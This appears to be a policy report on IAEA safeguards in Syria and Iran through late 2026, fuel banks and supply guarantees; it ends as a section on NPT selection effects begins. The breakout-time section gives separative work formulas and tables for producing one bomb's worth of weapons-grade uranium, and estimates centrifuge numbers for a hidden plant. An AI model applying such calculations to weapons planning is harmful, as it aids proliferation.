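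The larger discovery came from Syria itself, which told the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026 about a site other than the three. Israel had already been watching a store of nuclear material known as "Site 99", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and American diplomats had helped to arrange the disclosure. Grossi went there with inspectors in August. He said they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

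They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes were in 8,808 fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. Each rod therefore held about 6.2 kg of uranium on average. The small reactor at Yongbyon takes a similar load, about 8,000 rods containing 50 tonnes, which supports the agency's view that the two reactors were of the same kind.

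Excavation at the bombed site uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The IAEA also concluded that Syria had made the fuel itself and planned reprocessing work at one of the related locations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but declined to judge Assad's intentions.

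The uranium could not have fuelled a bomb without a reactor or an enrichment plant, but enough of it to load a plutonium-producing reactor had sat outside safeguards for almost nineteen years, through most of a civil war. A special inspection in 2008 might have found traces at the related locations, as the sampling in 2024 did. It might still have missed the store, because the agency would have needed to know which site to ask to visit.

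On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the non-compliance finding (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*, 2026). The uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA cameras, and the excavation continues. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's part in the project any further (Al-Monitor, 2026).

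## Iran from 2002 to 2026

By June 2025 the IAEA had checked nearly all of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which could supply about ten bombs, but it has not been able to verify the material since. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors suspected for years that there was uranium they had not seen. Iran had enriched its uranium at plants that inspectors visited regularly. The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment, so making the material under inspection did not in itself break the safeguards rules.

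### From exposure to referral

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz, to enrich uranium, and at Arak, to make heavy water. Iran had bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network, which also supplied Libya.

The construction may have been legal. Iran was then normally required to send the IAEA a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. But Iran had clearly broken its safeguards agreement in other ways. It had imported uranium without reporting it, used some to test centrifuges, and secretly separated a little plutonium in a Tehran laboratory.

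Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking swab samples at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric until August 2003, and refurbished the building in the meantime. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there, but said the highly enriched particles had come from imported second-hand parts. The IAEA later found that explanation largely plausible.

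The Board was slow to act on these findings. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes a dispute over whether the IAEA should report "non-compliance". The United States wanted it to, because the agency's Statute appears to require that non-compliance be referred to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could choose his words, and in November 2003 he wrote of "breaches" instead. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the exposure.

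Iran changed its behaviour more during the delay than after the referral. It suspended enrichment, with interruptions, from late 2003 until early 2006, and American intelligence agencies later concluded that it had halted its organised weapons work in the autumn of 2003. Exposure, the American invasion of Iraq that spring, or both may have prompted this. After the referral, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, several of which imposed sanctions, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

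In 2009 Western leaders revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies had found it, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright leads. The institute thinks Iran designed Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium. So outsiders exposed both of the main hidden enrichment plants, although inspectors did much to establish what Iran had done.

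### What the 2015 deal added

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to running 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, down from about 19,000 installed machines of all types. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, keep more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium, or enrich at Fordow at all. It also had to rebuild the unfinished reactor at Arak so that the reactor could not make significant amounts of plutonium. Governments lifted most of the sanctions only after inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done the initial work, including sending most of its enriched uranium abroad.

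Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and accepted checks that no other state had accepted. Inspectors could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and follow uranium from the mine onwards. A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, and both are much harder to divert when inspectors have counted them from the start.

The negotiators also planned for refusals like North Korea's. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes to require access, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany could approve a request without Russia or China. Critics rightly objected that Iran could empty a small workshop in 24 days, but Iran had much longer to clear Kalaye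 Electric and still left traces of uranium.

A similar rule made it hard to block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the Security Council would have to vote to keep sanctions lifted, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

### How the deal bought time

The time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb is called its breakout time. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's from two or three months to at least a year. The standard measure of enrichment effort, the separative work unit, gives a way to check this:

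separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting uranium, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units of work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550.

| Starting material | Amount needed for one significant quantity | Separative work units | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
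|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 5% enriched | 620 kg | 1,070 | 12 weeks |
| 20% enriched | 160 kg | 260 | 3 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 49 kg | 62 | 5 days |

These figures assume that the waste contains 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20% uranium-235 respectively. They leave out the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment and to turn the product into metal.

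The cap on the stockpile therefore mattered about as much as the cap on centrifuges. The 203 kg that Iran could keep contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. If Iran had used up that stockpile first and then enriched natural uranium for the rest, it would have needed about 4,470 units of work, which would have taken just under a year. This agrees well with the American estimate.

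A year is long enough for inspectors to notice the work and governments to respond, provided it takes place where inspectors can see it. The one-year estimate does not cover a hidden plant, so checks on mines and workshops were also needed. The limits on centrifuges would start to expire after ten years.

The deal was weaker on Iran's past work. In December 2015 the IAEA reported no credible signs of weapons-related work after 2009, but said it had been unable to settle some questions about earlier activities. The Board closed its consideration of that work anyway. The institute says the IAEA paused its investigation until 2018. That year Israel seized an archive of Iranian documents on the weapons programme, and the IAEA began asking about places it had never visited.

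### Withdrawal and reduced access

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then enlarged its stockpile. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 20% and then to 60%.

The sequence is good evidence that the limits worked while both sides kept to them, but it reveals little about what Iran would have done when they expired. Iran stopped keeping to the limits after the United States had already taken back much of what it had offered, which weakens the argument opponents of the deal could make that Iran was only waiting for the limits to expire.

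In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial in The Jewish Press, reports that Iran has argued the American withdrawal freed it from the deal's inspection terms. That argument is reasonable for rights that only the deal had created, but it does not apply to Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974. The IAEA also considers Code 3.1 binding, because Iran cannot change it without the agency's consent.

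| Period | Where inspectors could go in Iran |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared facilities, centrifuge workshops, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared facilities, including the working enrichment plants |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Undamaged facilities only |
| From 28 February 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power station only |

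Inspectors could still detect changes at the declared plants after 2021. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without informing them, and their swabs picked up particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran said the particles resulted from an unintended fluctuation. But inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not tell how many it might have elsewhere.

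### The finding and the strikes

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported on four undeclared sites that it had been investigating since 2019. It concluded that three had belonged to an undeclared, organised nuclear programme, and that Iran had later kept nuclear material or equipment from that programme at the fourth, Turquz-Abad, until 2018. The IAEA did not know where the material or equipment had gone. The institute identifies the programme as Iran's weapons effort of the early 2000s.

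On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, for failing since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The Board also said that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any.

The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Iran agreed to an immediate inspection, and inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning.

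Israel, joined by the United States from 22 June, damaged seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also hit the unfinished reactor near Arak. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day of the attacks and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

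Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for visiting all the declared sites. UN sanctions returned on 28 September after Britain, France and Germany started the deal's veto-proof procedure for restoring them. When the IAEA Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The resolution probably did little to reduce inspectors' access, since the IAEA had already reported, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

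By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. It had not let them into any of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### Ten significant quantities without a record

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. This contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The uncertainty in the estimate is small, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the other 8 kg contained at most about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. The stock would make slightly fewer bombs than the number of significant quantities, because further enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. If each bomb required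 49 kg of this uranium, the stock would be enough for nine.

Iran also had about 6,024 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. That stock contained more uranium-235, up to 301 kg, but turning it into weapons-grade material takes about 17 times as much work per bomb.

The two gaps in the IAEA's knowledge are more serious together than alone. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, about 700 first-generation centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in roughly five weeks. A building for 700 centrifuges is much easier to hide than Natanz, and the IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021. The missing centrifuge record therefore matters even after the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working, though it is not evidence that a hidden plant is operating.

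The enrichment plant at Isfahan is the most obvious worry. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex there, and Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same complex, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material. In February the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance, but it could not tell from satellite images what they carried.

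Access would not immediately restore continuity of knowledge. By December 2026 almost eighteen months had passed, and the goal is to detect a diversion within one month. Inspectors would have to find the containers, measure their contents and compare the total with the June 2025 figure. A shortfall of 42 kg of the most enriched uranium, less than a tenth of the stock, would amount to one significant quantity. Iran might say that the missing material was under rubble or had leaked from a broken container, and inspectors might be unable to tell whether this was true.

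### Did the 2026 war reach nuclear sites?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and news reports have differed on whether they hit nuclear sites. They did. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, lists the damage that the agency saw in satellite images:

- At Natanz, the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant and, later, other buildings with no nuclear function.
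- At Bushehr, a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor.
- At Khondab, near Arak, severe damage to the plant that makes heavy water.

Part of the confusion comes from timing and definitions. On 2 March Grossi told the Board that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear facility, according to *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026) by ANVS, the Dutch regulator. The IAEA confirmed the damage at Natanz the next day. The heavy water plant does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards rules, and the Cyprus Mail (2026) wrote in November only that there had been no *major* strikes on nuclear sites since 2025.

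Iran gave the Board a much higher count of 17 waves of strikes on safeguarded sites over the two years, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*. Its ambassador in Vienna also said that the United States had bombed safeguarded facilities again after breaking a memorandum signed in June 2026. The IAEA's June report predates those alleged attacks, so it neither confirms nor rules them out.

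### Is access owed during a war?

France, Germany, Britain and the United States argued in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the Board, that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They added that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged sites. More broadly, they worried that the precedent might lead other governments to choose which obligations to meet.

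Iran replies that it has not suspended anything and is unable to comply. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, argues that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to fulfil or circumstances fundamentally change. He points out that the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. He blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge, and notes that the agency has never reported the diversion of any Iranian material.

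The legal argument is weak as a general excuse. The International Court of Justice sets strict conditions for both pleas and rejected them in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. Iran's 2025 law openly suspended cooperation, although Najafi now describes it differently. Iran also admitted inspectors to undamaged sites between the two rounds of attacks, so inspection was possible in at least part of the country. A non-compliance finding doesn't require proof of diversion, because hiding nuclear work from inspectors is itself a breach.

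The argument is stronger for the bombed sites while fighting continues, and Iran's fear about its data deserves to be taken seriously. Iran says it has no guarantee that the United States, a member of the Board, would not use inspection results to choose targets. It also cites an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium, and such reports go to governments that have bombed the country. There is also a precedent in Iraq, where US intelligence used the separate UN weapons inspectorate for eavesdropping, according to American officials who spoke to reporters in 1999.

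The IAEA might reduce this problem by confirming the amount of uranium without sharing its location. In the 1990s, it withheld its detailed findings on South Africa from member states. Iran would still have to trust that nobody would leak or steal the information, and other governments would have to accept a conclusion they could not check.

In a joint statement with Iran in November 2026, Russia and China backed Iran's position that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attacks (Israel National News, 2026). But the missing uranium is one of the main reasons for the threats. If Iran will not allow full inspections without security, and the United States and Israel will not offer security while the uranium is missing, neither side has a reason to act first.

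Iran may be refusing because it fears a third bombing campaign against whatever survived, or because it wants to keep the option of building a weapon. It could easily have both motives, and inspectors cannot distinguish between them from outside.

### The Board's decisions in 2026

The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. At the June 2026 meeting, 21 members voted to demand access, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 10 members abstained, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments argued that each delay had given Iran a chance to cooperate but none had produced results. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September.

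The referral could add little pressure, because UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier. Russia and China do not accept those sanctions as valid. They voted against adopting the agenda when the Council met on 27 October, but it passed with 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Before the November Board meeting, the IAEA told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant. It also suggested a gradual series of technical steps to prepare for the inspectors' return, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Inspectors had made only two visits in Iran in the previous three months, both to Bushehr. On 18 November Grossi said that Iran was tying their return to a wider political agreement. The next day the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's deputy foreign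 minister had already said that inspectors would not get access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

Iran has hardened its position since the meeting. In an interview cited in JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, though he said that Iran's official nuclear doctrine had not changed. On 29 November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack. At the start of December inspectors still had no access to the bombed plants or to the Isfahan plant they had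 been due to visit on 13 June 2025.

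## Fuel banks and supply guarantees

Iran has long said that it enriches uranium because it cannot trust other countries to keep selling it reactor fuel. Governments have set up fuel reserves and supply guarantees partly to take that argument away from Iran and any state that might copy it. They reason that a state with nuclear power stations builds its own enrichment plant because it fears a supplier will cut off its fuel for political reasons, and that a credible promise of replacement fuel would remove both the fear and the need for the plant.

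Fuel banks and supply guarantees can discourage states from enriching uranium only if two doubtful assumptions hold: that fear of a cut-off is a main reason for enriching, and that the promise covers the kind of cut-off the state has in mind.

### The reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's reserve is a much smaller version of the stockpile that Eisenhower proposed in 1953. It began when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million if others gave $100 million. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Kazakhstan provided a site at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the east of the country. The Board approved the reserve in December 2010, but the uranium did not arrive until late 2019.

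The store holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in 60 cylinders. That is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Operators usually replace about a third of the fuel every 12 to 18 months, so the reserve could keep one large reactor running for three to four and a half years. About 440 reactors were operating worldwide in 2021, so the reserve could not make up for a general breakdown of the market.

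The IAEA sets five conditions for a purchase:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power station.
- The state cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The agency's latest annual report found no diversion of the state's declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

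The director general decides whether a state qualifies and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not have to vote on each request. This makes it harder for a rival government to block one. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train towards a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel. The buyer may use the uranium only in a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent.

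The reserve holds uranium hexafluoride, which must be made into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it. Assemblies differ between reactor designs, and a government that wants to cut off a customer could also put pressure on the fuel factory. Transport is another weak point because Kazakhstan, where the reserve is stored, has no ocean port. The agency has transit agreements with Russia and China, so a state on bad terms with both might not get its uranium. The first delivery to the reserve, from France through a Russian port, took more than four weeks.

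No state appears to have used the reserve. Its operator said in August 2024 that none had requested any of the uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The IAEA still lists the stock as the full 90 tonnes, which is consistent with the operator's statement but does not prove it, because a buyer would have paid to replace any uranium it took.

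### Angarsk and the British guarantee

Russia keeps a separate reserve of about 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. Under an agreement in force since January 2011, Russia would supply this uranium to the IAEA, which would pass it on to a member state. The uranium stays in Russia until then, so the reserve does little to reassure a state that fears Russia will cut it off.

The British guarantee is a government promise rather than a fuel reserve. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), a supplier's government promises not to interrupt an existing contract, and the IAEA also signs. The promise costs almost nothing and lasts up to three years. The government can still stop deliveries if its international obligations or published export rules require it to, and those rules include national law, which it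 can change.

None of these three arrangements requires the customer to give up enrichment. Many governments would have rejected such a condition because they see enrichment as part of their right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. A state can therefore accept a guarantee and still build an enrichment plant.

Russia asks more of states that join its International Uranium Enrichment Center, also at Angarsk. Members own a share of the company, but they are supposed to have no plans to enrich uranium themselves and get no access to Russia's technology. *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008) traces the idea to a failed 2005 proposal that Iran share ownership of a plant in Russia. Withholding the technology is a sensible precaution, given that Khan stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands.

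Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took shares in the Russian centre. None was close to building an enrichment plant, so their membership is weak evidence that the offer dissuaded any country from building one.

### How often do states lose their fuel?

Political cut-offs of nuclear fuel have rarely shut down a power station. The United States stopped supplying enriched uranium to India's Tarapur reactors after tightening its export law in 1978, but France took over in the early 1980s and the reactors kept running. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) points out that most countries have no difficulty buying fuel. Britain acknowledged in its proposal that the market was working well.

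The enrichment market depends on few sellers. Acton (2015), in *International Nuke Bank Aims to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, said that one Russian company and one European consortium dominated it and that newcomers faced high barriers. A state in a dispute with both Russia and Europe would have reason to worry about its fuel supply.

But a country could protect its fuel supply more cheaply by buying fuel early and storing it. Kazakhstan, which is preparing to build its first nuclear power station since independence, plans to do this even though the IAEA's reserve is on its territory. It wants to keep spare fuel assemblies at each station and set aside uranium deposits for later generations, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). Storing assemblies also avoids having to find a factory to make them.

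### What states wanted in the 1970s

Cleary examined four American attempts in the 1970s to stop a country from acquiring plants that make nuclear fuel.

| Country | What it wanted | What the United States did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1974–78 | A reprocessing plant | Proposed multinational ownership, then offered to buy back used fuel | Iran rejected both; a 1978 draft ruled out reprocessing American-supplied fuel in Iran, but neither leader signed it |
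| Brazil, 1975–77 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants from West Germany | Pressed West Germany, but would not risk the alliance | The sale went ahead under safeguards; Brazil later learned to make fuel in a secret programme |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | A French reprocessing plant | Threatened to withdraw troops and civil nuclear help | South Korea cancelled the purchase |
| Pakistan, 1972–80 | A French reprocessing plant | Offered 100 fighter aircraft, cut aid and pressed France | France cancelled the sale; Pakistan turned to enrichment |

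South Korea and Pakistan wanted weapons, so a promise of reactor fuel would not have addressed their motive. Pakistan's only power reactor at the time, a Canadian heavy-water model, did not need enriched uranium.

Brazil best fits the theory behind fuel guarantees. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium, and Brazil chose West Germany as its main supplier, mostly because it would sell Brazil an enrichment plant. A reliable fuel guarantee might have made that plant harder to justify. But Brazil's military government also wanted prestige and independence, and hoped to overtake Argentina's nuclear programme.

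In Cleary's account, a country was most likely to give up fuel-making if it considered its relationship with the United States vital and believed that fuel-making would endanger it. The United States often held back some of its influence because it also wanted arms sales, reactor contracts or help against the Soviet Union. These cases are only an indirect test of fuel reserves, because no country was offered one and most of the disputes were about reprocessing. They are better evidence about countries' motives, and in most of them fear of a fuel shortage was at most a minor motive.

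### Iran's suppliers after 1979

Iran has more reason than most countries to distrust suppliers. In the mid-1970s the Shah lent $1 billion to help build Eurodif, a large enrichment plant in France, and Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake with a right to a share of the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When it later asked for the uranium, France refused, arguing that the contract had lapsed. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991. Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

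Other suppliers withdrew from Iran too. The German company building the Bushehr power reactor stopped work in 1979 and never resumed it. The United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and Iran eventually got replacement fuel from Argentina.

By 2009, the Tehran Research Reactor was running low on fuel, and the United States, Russia and France proposed a swap. Iran would send about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad, Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, and France would make it into fuel for the reactor. Iran did not want to give up its uranium and then wait about a year for the fuel. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20% itself. It stopped enriching to that level in 2014 and resumed in 2021.

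Iran therefore had reason to distrust foreign suppliers, but that distrust does not fully explain its enrichment programme. Iran had no nuclear power station in operation in the 1980s, so none went without fuel. Russia later finished Bushehr and has supplied its fuel, so the station did not need fuel from the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran also hid uranium imports and centrifuge tests that it could have declared if it had wanted only protection against another refusal like Eurodif's.

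The IAEA's reserve would not have helped Iran much. A state cannot buy from it while the Board is considering an issue with that state's safeguards, and the Board has been considering Iran's for most of the time since 2003. The rule is sensible, because the agency should not sell uranium to a state that may be breaking its safeguards agreement. But suppliers are most likely to cut off states they suspect of wanting weapons, and those states are unlikely to qualify for the reserve.

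### Can an unused reserve still be useful?

Supporters can reply that the reserve is useful even if no country ever draws on it. It might also discourage cut-offs, because a supplier gains less by stopping deliveries if the customer can get uranium elsewhere. The initial pledges of about $150 million were enough to set up the reserve and run it until 2036, a low price if it persuades even one country not to enrich uranium.

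A fuel reserve also weakens a state's excuse for enriching its own uranium. If a state with good access to fuel still insists on its own enrichment plant, other governments have more reason to suspect another motive. The reserve could have this effect even if it never sold any uranium.

There is little sign of either effect so far. Cut-offs were already rare before the reserve opened, so their rarity since then is weak evidence that it works. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the first cylinders reached Kazakhstan. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, according to CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*. The UAE shows that a country can build a large nuclear industry without making its own fuel, but American reactor cooperation and ordinary fuel contracts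 explain its choice better than an international reserve does.

Saudi Arabia is a more recent test of whether the excuse still works. It has no power reactors, and a country needs about 20 before making its own fuel pays off, according to Truthdig's opinion article *The Worst Nuclear Deal in History*. Even so, its nuclear agreement with the United States, signed on 22 July 2026, allows for possible enrichment. The two countries would study the economics for two years and, if they agreed that a plant was necessary, American companies and foreign suppliers could build one to enrich uranium to about 5%. The limit could later rise to nearly 20%, according to Aliyeva's *US–Saudi Arabia deal allows uranium enrichment*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

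According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the United States had pressed its partners for more than a decade to give up enrichment and reprocessing, although Cleary notes that by 2012 it was already deciding case by case. The UAE's agreement, the most successful case, allows the country to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal, so the Saudi agreement could reopen that one too. The Saudi agreement may never take effect, because President Donald Trump said the day after the signing that Saudi Arabia would first have to normalise relations with Israel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

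### A shared enrichment plant for Iran

Several countries could also own an enrichment plant together. In May 2025, Iran proposed such a joint venture with Arab states and some American involvement. Iranian officials cited by Iran International said the venture would enrich uranium to low levels and export it to the partners, with international monitors on site and no expiry date. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States denied the two sides had discussed a joint venture.

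On 31 May the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a proposal that included a regional consortium, an idea Oman had raised. The United States wanted the consortium's plant outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reported that Iran could have continued low-level enrichment while the countries worked out the details. A senior Iranian official said a consortium based abroad was "certainly doomed to fail". Omani and Saudi officials proposed a site in the Gulf as a compromise, according to Middle East Eye. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected any halt to enrichment inside Iran on 4 June, according to *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025), and Israel attacked nine days later.

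The location matters so much because the host keeps the plant if the partnership breaks down. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, supported multinational plants in public but in private called the idea a "fraud" and warned that a plant in a country that wanted weapons would be "just a cover". He thought that if the host threw out its foreign partners, they might not even protest, for fear of damaging other interests. Iran worries instead about plants abroad, because it once owned part of one and got no uranium from it.

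Foreign staff in a shared plant would probably notice quickly if Iran changed the connections between centrifuges, and seizing the plant would mean an open break with several neighbours at once. But the staff could not detect a hidden plant elsewhere. Keeping the technology secret, as Russia does at Angarsk, would achieve little in Iran, which already builds its own centrifuges.

The idea returned in smaller forms in 2026. In February, Iran suggested a regional consortium to make fuel plates from enriched uranium, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Mulls Shipping Enriched Uranium to Russia*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. In April, after the second war began, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said the United States had backed out of a plan for a consortium inside Iran, with American and Saudi participation, to dilute the country's enriched uranium.

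### Sending the uranium to Kazakhstan

According to Vesti Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*, Grossi told the Financial Times that Kazakhstan had said in May 2026 it was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal. Kazakhstan had supplied Iran with 60 tonnes of natural uranium as part of the 2015 deal.

The IAEA's fuel reserve has no authority to store or dilute highly enriched uranium, so it could not take in the Iranian material without a new arrangement. That would need its own legal agreements, money and probably buildings, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026). Kazakhstan can offer experience of storing uranium for the agency and acceptable relations with both sides.

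Reports have conflicted on whether Iran would export its highly enriched uranium. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute the uranium and transfer it to a third party. On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report of a proposal under which Iran would dilute its 60% enriched uranium, perhaps with a third country's help, and continue enriching to 3.67% at home. On 11 November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the security chief had ruled out exporting it.

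Diluting the uranium inside Iran would be much less reassuring than exporting it. Diluting all 440.9 kg from 60% to 3.67% would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is less than half of what a large power reactor needs for one refuelling, but more than 40 times the stock that the 2015 deal allowed Iran to keep. Enriching it back to weapons grade would take far more work than starting from 60%, which would give inspectors more time if Iran let them in and had no hidden enrichment plant.

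## Whether treaty membership changed what states chose

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have pursued nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but the treaty may not have changed any member's choice. The states that joined may have been the ones that did not want weapons anyway, a problem researchers call a selection effect.

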